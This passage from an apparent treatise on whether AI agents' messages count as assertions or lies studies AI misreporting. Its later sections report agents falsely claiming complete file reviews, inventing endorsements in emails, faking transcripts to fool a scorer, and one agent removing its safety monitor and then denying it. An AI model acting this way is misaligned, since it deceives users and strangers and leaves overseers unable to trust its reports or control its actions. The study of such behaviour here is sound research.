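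Searle thought that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what she promises. Such a promise may still bind her. A builder who agrees to finish by June when he has no hope of doing so is normally liable for the delay, as long as there was a contract. The same would apply to the firm if the return of the pallets was part of the settlement. But if an agent tells the *manager* "I'll chase them on Monday" and doesn't run on Monday, he has no such claim, because the only firm that could answer for the promise is his own.

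### Whether institutional acts are legal fictions

A fictionalist might take these cases as support, because courts enforce contracts that nobody read and signatures that nobody wrote, and both look rather like fictions. On this view, the law may rely on make-believe, and the agent's outputs may belong to a game that the supplier, the insurer and the firm are all playing.

The law contains fictions. In *Mostyn v Fabrigas* (1774), a man from Minorca sued the island's governor in London. Courts then required a case to have arisen in England, so the pleadings placed Minorca in the London ward of Cheap. Nobody believed this, but the governor wasn't allowed to dispute it. The legal theorist Lon Fuller defined a legal fiction as a statement that its author knows to be at least partly false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful. The plea about Minorca fits his definition. It also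 resembles make-believe in Walton's sense, because everyone had to proceed as if something they disbelieved were true.

Most institutional acts involve no falsehood of this kind. Two firms that sign a contract aren't pretending to have one. When chess players replace a lost rook with a bottle top, the bottle top really is a rook in their game, whereas a doll doesn't become a baby when children pretend it is one. A better example for the fictionalist is the rule that treats the software's output as the firm's own act. But UNCITRAL classes automated systems as tools with no will of their own, and on that view the rule involves no pretence either, because a firm that orders goods through software has ordered them itself.

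Even a true legal fiction works differently from make-believe. A judge could apply the rule about Minorca without imagining the island next to Cheapside, and the governor couldn't avoid the rule by refusing to pretend. Players in Walton's games have to consider themselves subject to the rules, but contract law would require the supplier to pay on 14 March even if everyone there thought contracts were nonsense. If we call such arrangements "fictions" because they exist only because people accept certain rules, then money is a fiction too, and the word no longer explains what is special about text from a machine.

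The claim about the warehouse would be a problem even if every institutional act were a fiction. Legal rules can settle what people must do and what courts must assume. A rule could treat a form as having arrived on Friday even though the server was down until Monday, or require an insurer that misses a deadline to pay as if the pallets were damaged. But no rule can make it true that someone asked the warehouse, and the insurer reading the form wants to know whether someone did.

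## Messages between AI agents that no human reads

While settling a refund date with the supplier's agent, the firm's agent may repeat its claim: "Our warehouse confirmed that the pallets arrived damaged." The supplier's agent replies that 14 March would suit, and the supplier's bank sends the money that day. The clerk is on holiday, and nobody at either company reads the exchange. The claim is as false as it was in the email, but this time no person has believed it.

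Whether the firm's agent has asserted anything may depend on who the two agents work for. The firm and the supplier want different things, so the supplier has a reason to care whether it can hold the firm to what the firm's agent wrote. If the firm instead runs a second agent to manage its stock, and that agent sends the first a message that the warehouse has confirmed the damage, nobody outside the firm takes part in the exchange. The message looks more like an entry in the firm's own records than like telling somebody something, though it may be the source of the false email.

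Software also keeps logs, so a message that nobody reads at first may be read months later, for example when the supplier's auditor wants to know why the company paid. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, described a message board that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate with one another.

### Programs that "inform" each other

Computer scientists asked what such messages mean long before language models existed. In the 1990s they designed *agent communication languages*, in which every message has a label for the speech act it performs. A message in the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) might have the label "tell", along with a sender, a receiver and some content. Because of the label, the receiving program didn't have to work out whether a string was a statement or a question, but someone still had to define what a sender does by sending a "tell".

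Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* defines telling by the states of the two programs. Before one agent tells another something, the sender must believe it and know that the receiver wants to know about it. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes it. An agent "believes" whatever is true or provable according to its own store of information, and Labrou and Finin present the mental vocabulary only as a way of viewing the program.

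The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, took a similar approach. Under the standard that FIPA (2002) published, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a proposition φ only if

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ).

The sender, *i*, believes φ and doesn't believe that the receiver, *j*, already has a view on it, whether firm or uncertain. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ too (B*ⱼ*φ). The receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants it to believe the same, depending on how far it trusts the sender.

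By this definition, a lie can't be an "inform". If the firm's agent had nothing like a belief that the warehouse had confirmed the damage, its message either wasn't an "inform" or broke the standard. According to a footnote, the standard doesn't cover agents that might not want to be sincere. That is a serious limitation for the supplier, because a stranger's agent might not be sincere.

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected to the whole approach of basing rules for messages on agents' beliefs and intentions. Communication is public, but an outsider can't check whether an agent complies with such rules, because beliefs and intentions are private. Inspecting the program wouldn't necessarily help, since there is no accepted theory for determining which beliefs a given piece of code has. Something also plainly happens when two agents exchange messages,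 even if neither has the beliefs the rules require.

Singh proposed to define messages by the commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, who owes it, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. It also has a context, meaning the group or institution within which the two are dealing. Applied to the claim about the warehouse, an "inform" creates three commitments:

- The sender owes it to the receiver that the warehouse did confirm the damage.
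- The sender owes it to the receiver that it believes this.
- The sender owes it to the whole group that it has reason to know, so that if it says such a thing, the thing is so.

Anyone can test the first commitment by ringing the warehouse. An authority within the group, such as the operator of a marketplace, could rule on the third. Singh concedes that nobody can reliably test the second when the agents come from strangers, and leaves it out of the rules for such settings. An observer who records the commitments as agents send messages can then tell who has broken one. By inventing the check, the agent broke the first and third commitments, whatever its internal state.

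This fits the supplier's needs much better than FIPA's definition. But the value of a commitment created by a standard depends on what happens when somebody breaks it. Singh expects further commitments to govern that, for instance by prescribing some substitute performance, but a program has no money of its own to compensate a supplier. As with commitment accounts of human assertion, the commitment makes most sense if the firm is the debtor. The stock agent's message to its colleague then creates very little commitment, because the firm would be both debtor and creditor and could release itself whenever it liked.

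### What "completed" records

Today's agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025, lets one company's agent delegate a task to another's. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference guide to the protocol, a message has fields for its contents and for whether it comes from the client or the server. It has no dedicated field marking it as a statement, a request or a promise, so the receiving agent has to work that out from the words, as a person would.

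The protocol defines the states that a task can be in, including "completed", which means that the task has finished successfully. The record of a task's status must include the state and can also include a message and the time. The agent may attach its results, but the status doesn't have to include any evidence that they are right.

In the A2A protocol, the agent doing the work declares the task complete. The sample code in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), passes on the program's result and then reports "completed" with the text "Done!", without checking the result. The client can't check the work by watching it, because the protocol doesn't reveal the other agent's tools, memory or plan. A client that sees only an A2A status also can't use the test in *Empty Commitments*, which checks claims such as "Reminder set" by looking for the tool call behind them.

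The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, also uses "completed", but in a weaker sense. Its *Tasks* extension, for slow requests, marks a tool call "completed" even if it returned an error, and uses "failed" only for faults in the messaging itself. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both protocols, describes the same rule in the July 2026 version. Suppose the stock agent queries the warehouse's database through a tool, and the tool returns an error because the consignment has no record. The status will accurately be "completed", since the request ran to its end. If the next agent reads only the status, it may tell a supplier that somebody has checked the pallets.

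"Completed" therefore works partly like an umpire's call. It closes the task under the protocol even if the work was bad, but it also suggests that the work went well, which may be false. Ghumare notes that a client that sends a message to a finished task gets an error, so it would have to start a new task to ask who did the inspection. Under A2A, an agent also can't take back "completed" within the same task, as someone could take back an ordinary claim when challenged.

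### Whether anyone has to be listening

The case against treating these messages as assertions starts from the hearer's role. A speaker who asserts something offers it to the hearer to believe, and the hearer trusts her and can complain if it turns out to be false. If no recipient can believe, trust or complain, a message that triggers a payment may do so without telling anyone anything.

The supplier's agent can do some of this in a limited way. It may have states that function like beliefs, and it can ask for a photograph before it agrees to pay. It is much harder to see how it could be wronged. If it learned that nobody had checked the warehouse, it might handle the next complaint differently, but it would have no grievance of its own.

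Assertion may not need a hearer. Bill seemed to assert that the station was closed even though Lisa had left the room. A diary is a more extreme example, since a diarist who writes "I checked the pallets today" and then burns the book never meant anyone to read it. If she asserted something, assertion doesn't require *uptake*, which is a hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing. One could reply that she only recorded a judgement. But even if the diary entry is an assertion, it is weak evidence that the two agents' messages are assertions too. The entry seems to count because the diarist made up her mind about the pallets and wrote it down, and Bill also had something he wanted to tell Lisa. It is doubtful whether either agent believes anything.

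A better argument is that the supplier is the audience. If a machine in a company's post room scans and files a letter, the sender has written to the company, even if no employee has read the letter. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form contracts, likewise treats an electronic record as received even if no individual is aware of it. The supplier has arranged for its agent to read complaints and act on them, so a message to that agent is a message to the supplier. By the time the supplier finds out, it has lost money, and it can demand an explanation.

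On a commitment account, then, one company can tell another something false with no human involved on either side. Grice's account allows this only if the sending company's agent has the right intentions, because nobody at that company intended anyone to believe the check had happened.

The case of the auditor who reads the log in June makes the commitment account more attractive. If the message became an assertion only when she read it, the supplier paid in March because of a claim that nobody had yet made. It is more natural to say that the firm made its claim in March and she found out about it in June. The stock agent's message is different because if the firm's own auditor finds it, she has found a false entry in the firm's records, and the firm hasn't necessarily told anyone anything. This would change if the firm kept the log *in order to* inform its managers or a regulator. A ship's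 officer, for example, writes the log for whoever may need it later, so a false entry misinforms its first reader even if that person reads it years afterwards.

In English criminal law, a person can make a representation to a machine. Before the Fraud Act 2006, judges understood deception as getting a person to believe something false, so it was doubtful whether anyone could deceive a machine. Section 2(5) of the Act avoids this difficulty by allowing a representation to count as made when someone submits it, in any form, to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The offence doesn't require that anyone believed the representation or acted on it.

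Under the Act, a representation can be made to software, but the offence still requires a person who acts dishonestly, knows that the representation is or might be untrue, and intends a gain or a loss. If the manager typed the false claim into the supplier's system, he could be guilty even though only software read it. If his agent sends it without his knowledge, the supplier's system may have received a representation, but no dishonest person made it. Someone who thinks that assertion needs a hearer with a mind can also note that the Act's wording is that a representation "may be regarded as made" to a device, so Parliament may simply have chosen to treat such cases like ordinary ones.

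### Messages as signals

A third view concerns how the messages work rather than who is speaking. David Lewis described the simplest case in *Convention* (1969). Before the British marched in 1775, the sexton of Boston's Old North Church and Paul Revere agreed on a code: one lantern if the soldiers came by land, two if by sea. The sexton could see what the soldiers were doing but had to rely on Revere, who couldn't see them, to warn the countryside. Both did well if Revere's warning matched what the sexton saw, and any code would work if they both kept to it.

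In Lewis's account, people follow a code because they know what to expect of each other. Brian Skyrms argued in *Signals* (2010) that they don't need to know anything. If senders and receivers repeat what has worked before, a code can emerge by trial and error, even among bacteria. He measured what a signal conveys by how it changes the probabilities. Suppose one consignment in ten arrives damaged, but eight in ten do when an agent sends the message "damaged" about them. The message raises the probability of damage from 0.1 to 0.8, so it carries log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits in favour of damage.

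This view can describe falsehood and even deception without mentioning minds. A signal misinforms if it makes something untrue more probable, and Skyrms called this deception when it happens systematically, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. His examples include fireflies that imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The firm's agent would be deceptive in this sense if it regularly invented inspections to get refunds, but a single invented inspection would only be misinformation.

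But if use alone fixed a message's content, lies would stop being false once they became widespread enough. If every agent that wanted a refund learned to send "damaged", whatever the state of the goods, the message would no longer change the probability of damage. It would then carry no information about damage, so it couldn't be false about it. The auditor would disagree, because in English the sentence means that the pallets arrived damaged. Two agents that write in English don't set the meanings of their words by themselves. One could reply that the relevant use is everyone's use of English, but then the message has its ordinary meaning and the theory is no longer a special account of machines.

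Signals also differ from assertions because, as Lewis noticed, the simplest ones can be read equally well as statements or instructions. Two lanterns could mean "they are coming by sea" or "warn people that they are coming by sea". Likewise, if the supplier's software pays whenever it receives the word "damaged", the word could just as well mean "pay". Lewis thought a signal was more like a statement when the receiver had some discretion about how to respond. A supplier's agent that compares the complaint with the driver's delivery note has that discretion. The signalling view therefore seems right for private codes and automatic triggers, but less complete for two agents that argue about the evidence in English.

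### Nobody to imagine anything

The clerk believed that somebody was addressing her, so she wasn't playing make-believe. In the exchange between the agents, nobody is there either to hold a belief that would rule out make-believe or to imagine anything. If machine text has meaning only within a reader's game, as Mallory holds, the agents' messages have no meaning, and it is hard to explain how the agents agreed on 14 March rather than some other day.

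A prop can settle what people should imagine before anyone looks at it. The doll in the bath does this because the children have already started a game with it. A fictionalist could argue that the log might likewise settle what a later reader should imagine, but neither company has started a game with its refund system. The auditor isn't about to start one either, since she wants to know what the firm claimed and whether it was true.

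The fictionalist would be more consistent to accept that the messages mean nothing and treat them only as causes, as turning a key causes a lock to open. That is enough to explain the supplier's payment. This position is tenable, but it no longer uses make-believe to explain anything. The weaker version of fictionalism, on which only the speaker is imaginary, has the same problem, because someone has to imagine the speaker.

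### Bluffing in a declared game

Agents do sometimes play games with each other, and the rules may permit false statements. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had language models play a text version of *Among Us*, a game set on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and one or more are impostors, who kill crewmates and try not to get caught. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

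The researchers ran a hundred games for each of eleven combinations of crewmates and impostors, with four to eight players per game. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024. The researchers told each player its role and the rules but didn't script any lies. A second model, Gemini, then classified nearly 35,000 utterances by speech act and by type of deception.

About 98% of the utterances were directives, such as a proposal to check a room. Statements of fact made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. Of the utterances that Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or evasive talk) and 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no type of deception reliably predicted who won.

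Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the models prefer ambiguity to lying. The figures support this only weakly. A player that rarely states anything has few chances to state something false. Milkowski and Weninger also found that crewmates equivocate, though they have nothing to hide, so some of the equivocation may just be vague writing. The speech act labels were inconsistent too. When Gemini classified every utterance three times, all three labels matched for only 41% of them. Newer models may well play differently.

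One of the study's examples of a falsehood is an impostor's claim that it was in Medbay the whole time, when it was in Electrical after a kill. The spaceship is make-believe, but the claim isn't make-believe in the way an actor's lines are, because an actor playing a murderer doesn't want the audience to believe his alibi. The impostor's alibi works only if the other players, who can challenge it, accept it as a true account of the game and vote accordingly. So it is reasonable to call the bluff a false assertion *about the game*, at least if the players can assert anything.

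It differs from the claim about the warehouse in what it commits anyone to. Singh's notion of context helps explain the difference, because the same sentence can create different commitments in different groups. Every player knows from the rules that some players will mislead them, and nobody owes anyone an explanation when the game ends. The players also have no principals who stand to lose money. The researchers, who read the logs afterwards, knew the roles and weren't misled.

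A negotiation between two companies' agents falls somewhere in between. Buyers and sellers expect each other to do some bluffing about how far they will go, so if the firm's agent writes that it can't possibly wait beyond 14 March, the supplier's agent should perhaps discount this, as an experienced human negotiator would. Buyers and sellers have no such understanding about whether the warehouse confirmed the damage, and the firm's agent can't create one by treating the exchange as a game, because the supplier never agreed to that.

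## False reports by AI agents: what has been observed and measured

The pallet case is hypothetical, but real agents have made many statements like its agent's false claim to have checked with the warehouse. Some went to strangers, as the pallet email did. Researchers have measured agents' reports to their users about completed tasks much more systematically than their messages to strangers, because a user usually has a log of what the agent did and can compare the report with it, while someone who only receives an email has nothing to check it against.

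### Emails to charities and journalists

Four Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) sent most of the AI Village's false emails to charities in late 2025. Heifer International had refused the agents' benefits-screening tool in two written replies, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, so Tekofsky could compare what the agents later wrote about the charity with what it had told them.

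The false claim grew in stages. In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 took the polite refusal as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof". Sonnet 4.5 later wrote in emails that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but another agent had run that test. Opus 4.1 had also received a refusal. At first it mentioned Heifer only as social proof, but dozens of emails later it wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide.

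The agents sent a second batch of emails to promote a daily puzzle game, and this time their false claims did not come from a misread reply. Most of the agents were accurate at first but began making things up after about five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game in class. Sonnet 3.7 included user numbers and testimonials from such teachers.

Tekofsky doesn't explain how anyone established that most of the emails contained errors or inventions. The agents also read each other's messages, so many of the false claims about Heifer have a single origin and aren't independent failures. Comparing developers is also hard because OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails each. GPT-5 made up endorsements and Gemini wrote only truthful emails, but the Claude models had often stayed accurate for about their first seven. All of these models are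 now more than a year old, and Sage has since told its agents not to send unsolicited emails. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a false claim to outsiders can develop than of how often current agents make one.

### Reviews that agents left unfinished

A completion report is easier to check when the task's steps leave a trace. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models collections of files to review. One task was to look for security problems in a billing service, and another was to vet a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once, and the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

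A program then used the transcript to identify which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if the agent, or any helper agent it had started, had seen a single line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

An agent can leave a file unread without making a false report, as long as it admits the gap. To find out whether agents did so, Smyth and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare each agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files. In the incomplete reviews, agents most often claimed that they had read everything:

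| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these, claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims the review was complete or doesn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of incomplete reviews led to misleading reports. An agent that merely omits the gap hasn't stated anything false, though a court might still find a representation in what it did say. The report contained a false statement in 52.8% of incomplete reviews, or 35.9% of all runs.

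The false claims concealed real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six of the models to give parts of the work to helper agents. With helpers, the agents covered more files, but they were no more honest about the files they still missed, and the Claude models misled their users more often than without helpers. One possible reason, which Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, is that the model can pass on helpers' claims "without verifying them". An agent that deals with suppliers could likewise report that someone had checked the warehouse because a stock agent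 had told it so.

These percentages can't be applied to agents' work in general. The study used only five tasks, all of them reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

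### Reports to working programmers

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 435 completion reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which programmers used coding agents on their own projects. Each report came from a different session. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another checked the results. They found at least one *unfaithful* claim in 162 reports (37%), and 57 of these contained three or more.

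A claim is unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. A claim that goes further than the records may still be true. If the firm's agent reports that the pallets are crushed when it has no evidence, its report is unfaithful even if the pallets are in fact crushed. The share of reports that contain something false is therefore probably lower than 37%.

Yang and colleagues also looked at 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user was waiting for) hadn't changed. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, found that it started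 in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

The claims most like the invented warehouse check are those that misreport what the agent itself did. Only 13 claims, about 4% of the total, were of this kind. Invented actions are probably underrepresented, because the sample consists of claims that users challenged, and a program that freezes is much easier to notice than a check that never took place.

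*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which uses the same collection, gives some clear examples. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had uploaded changes, but its log contained no upload. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, but it leaves a user who reads only the report with very little to check it against.

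Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used an AI judge, which classified 35.3% of the agents' claims as unsupported by the logs. They draw no conclusion from this figure because the judge was unreliable. When they coded 99 claims by hand, they found support for 36% of them, whereas the judge had found support for 67%. The 35.3% figure is close to Yang and colleagues' 37% only by coincidence, since the first is a share of claims and the second a share of reports.

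That leniency matters to a firm that wants to use one AI system to check another's reports, but the method of checking makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records and looks for the patterns they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector's underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

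Both versions could read the agent's records. The supplier's clerk has only the email, so she couldn't use either version. Programmers can also run the software to see whether it works. Even for them, resolving a challenged claim typically took three more messages, and 4.3 on average.

### What developers have disclosed

AI developers publish test results in *system cards*, documents about a model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that discusses Anthropic's June 2026 card, models in one test had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the newer Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

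The figure for Fable 5 differs sharply from its result in the file reviews, where it falsely claimed completeness in 73.6% of its incomplete runs, but the two evaluations measure different things. A failed test appears in the session record, so a model that summarises the session honestly only has to pass it on. An unread file leaves no error message, so an agent has to compare what it opened with what the user asked for. Models may have become much better at reporting bad news they have received without becoming much better at noticing what they left out. The pallet email is more like the file reviews, because no inspection had taken place and the agent's records therefore contained no failed inspection to report.

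A newer model may also do worse under some conditions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often follows a deployer's instructions to assert things that, in Anthropic's words, "it knows to be false". A firm could give its agent such instructions without mentioning warehouse checks, for example by telling it to assure suppliers that every complaint has been verified.

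In October 2026, OpenAI described a false denial by a coding agent inside the company. While moving a program, the agent removed the program's connection to a safety monitor so that the code would match a reference version. It then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra.

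OpenAI suggested that the agent's behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence. That could explain why an agent would remove a monitor to finish its job, but it less naturally explains the denial, which did nothing to make the code match. The company says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, and this one became known because OpenAI could examine its own agent's actions.

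### What the agent had in its context

These rates don't show what state the agent was in when it made a false report. The most accessible evidence of that state is the agent's *context*, the text it had available at the time, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. A false report could contradict something in the context or have no support there.

Opus 4.1's emails about Heifer are a case of contradiction. Tekofsky found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof in the agent's memory notes, which the system includes in all its prompts. So the information that the emails were wrong was in the prompt each time the agent wrote one. This doesn't show that the information influenced the emails, and the notes also contained a colleague's message suggesting the emails were accurate.

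The published accounts of the monitoring case describe no such conflicting message. The agent had removed the monitor during the same job, so its denial contradicted its own record of the edit, unless that record was no longer in its context when it answered the user.

When an agent invents test results or falsely reports reading a file, there is usually a gap in its list of tool calls. The model can find the gap only by comparing the list with its report. An agent that used helpers has even weaker evidence. Smyth and colleagues could search the helpers' complete transcripts, but the main agent may have received only a summary, with no record of which files its helpers had skipped.

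An agent can also lose the record that it made something up. OpenAI's o3, which took part in the AI Village in 2025, often filled gaps with plausible placeholders, such as a made-up Twitter name and password. The system periodically compressed o3's memory, which could delete the note that the details were made up but keep the details. When the model later repeated an invented name, it might then have nothing in its context to show that the name was false. Tekofsky's team checked how often models invented such data and then lost track of the fact that it was fake, and found that o3 did this far more than the others.

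Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point to another possible source of false reports, which is the agent's own plan. If an agent writes "I'll check with the warehouse" and then does something else, its final report might follow the plan instead of what happened. To test this, they reduced each plan *P*, log *L* and report *R* to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

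Repair = C(*R*, *P*) − C(*R*, *L*),

where C(*R*, *X*) is the largest share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in *X*. A positive result means that the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. This "repair" score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and in the sessions with the greatest departures the reports mostly resembled the abandoned plan.

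That result is weaker than it looks, because some of the rise follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The report can therefore match the plan better than the log, giving a positive score, only when the agent departs from its plan. The idea remains plausible, but evidence for it would have to come from particular claims that present an abandoned step as done.

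### Written reasoning and internal measurements

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this sometimes shows why they made a false statement. In its reasoning about Heifer, Sonnet 4.5 wrongly inferred from a polite reply that a review had been completed. When Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers for the puzzle game, it wrote in its reasoning that such figures would "demonstrate relevance", but wrote nothing about whether they were real.

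Sage had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each by November 2025. Tekofsky reports that nobody there had seen an agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lie, although other researchers had produced such cases in experiments. In the monitoring incident, ABC News reports that the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard before it took its coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The news accounts don't describe any reasoning about the denial.

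Reasoning that shows no intention to mislead is only modest evidence that the model had none, because the text may leave out what influenced the answer. In everyday use there may also be very little reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contain a separate record of the model's thinking, and that record is typically 40 characters long.

Researchers with access to a model can sometimes detect what its written reasoning leaves out by looking for patterns in its internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth and falsehood. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that patterns associated with rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. It also mentions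 large reductions in the model's misleading claims about its own actions.

A model's internal pattern for concealment might be active when the model reads about somebody else's cover-up or recognises that its action would look suspicious, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the model was trying to conceal something. The measurement is more informative if it predicts what the model does next.

Anthropic has tried to connect models' internal states to their choices when studying whether models realise they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses internal measurements to review each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the measurements connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it makes. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in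 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural audits. A similar score for false reports would measure whether the model internally represented a check as not done and whether this shaped the sentence it wrote.

The 43% also makes rates from any test harder to interpret. If a model reports more honestly when it recognises a test, its rate of false reports in real work will be higher than the test shows. cheema complains that Anthropic hasn't estimated how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Smyth and colleagues used neutral instructions to make their tasks look less like tests. They note that their figures are too low if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching.

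### Whether rewarding success produces false reports

Developers train agents with *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the agent's output and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader scores only the final report, an agent can score well by convincingly claiming to have finished. An honest report of partial work might score worse than a false report of complete work.

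Smyth and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. To fix this, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet in the file reviews they falsely claimed completeness in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and in 93.6% they either did so or didn't mention the gap. Nobody knows how the same models would have done without the new training, so these results don't prove that it had no effect. But they suggest that learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't automatically teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

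Agents have behaved similarly when they expected someone to examine their records. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test and thought the scorer would read their transcripts. Some experimented with falsifying those transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. This is a problem for every method that checks reports against logs, because those methods assume that the agent can't alter the log.

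Yang and colleagues mention a more direct example from Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. Judges gave its predictions higher scores when they contained assurances of success, so the system learned to insert them, and its scores rose although its predictions didn't become more accurate. This shows that this kind of reward can produce false assurances. But the system was simulating tools, not reporting on its own work, so the example doesn't show that such rewards produced the false assurances in completion reports.

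Another explanation doesn't require graders to have rewarded any false reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training tasks may have been easy enough for agents to finish nearly all of them. Agents' claims to have finished would then almost always have been true during training, and a model could have learned either to finish tasks or just to say it had. The difference would appear only later, on a task tedious enough for the agent to stop early. Graders could therefore have checked every report against the log without preventing the problem.

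Both explanations fit the finding that more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead when they had left files unread. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the copies' reports on tasks they sometimes fail to finish. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether reward causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work.

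## Lie, confabulation or the deployer's misrepresentation

Suppose the firm's agent ends the job by sending the manager the message "Claim filed, supplier confirmed," and copies in a customer who has been waiting for the goods on the pallets. The supplier did confirm, but the insurer's website never accepted the form, so the insurer has no claim. The customer assumes the firm will soon have the money to replace the goods, so doesn't buy them elsewhere.

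The manager may say that the agent lied to him. An engineer might say that it confabulated, and the customer's lawyer would probably say that the firm misrepresented the facts. The first two descriptions concern how the agent came to produce the sentence, while the lawyer's concerns who is responsible for it.

### What each word requires

The most widely accepted definition of lying has four parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement needn't be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, so he is lying by this definition, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

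The definition requires only a statement, not an assertion, so even a joke can be a lie if the joker intends people to believe it. This doesn't make lying much easier for software. On a common account, from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, a speaker making a statement must have a belief about what the words standardly mean and intend the hearer to recognise that the speaker is using them that way.

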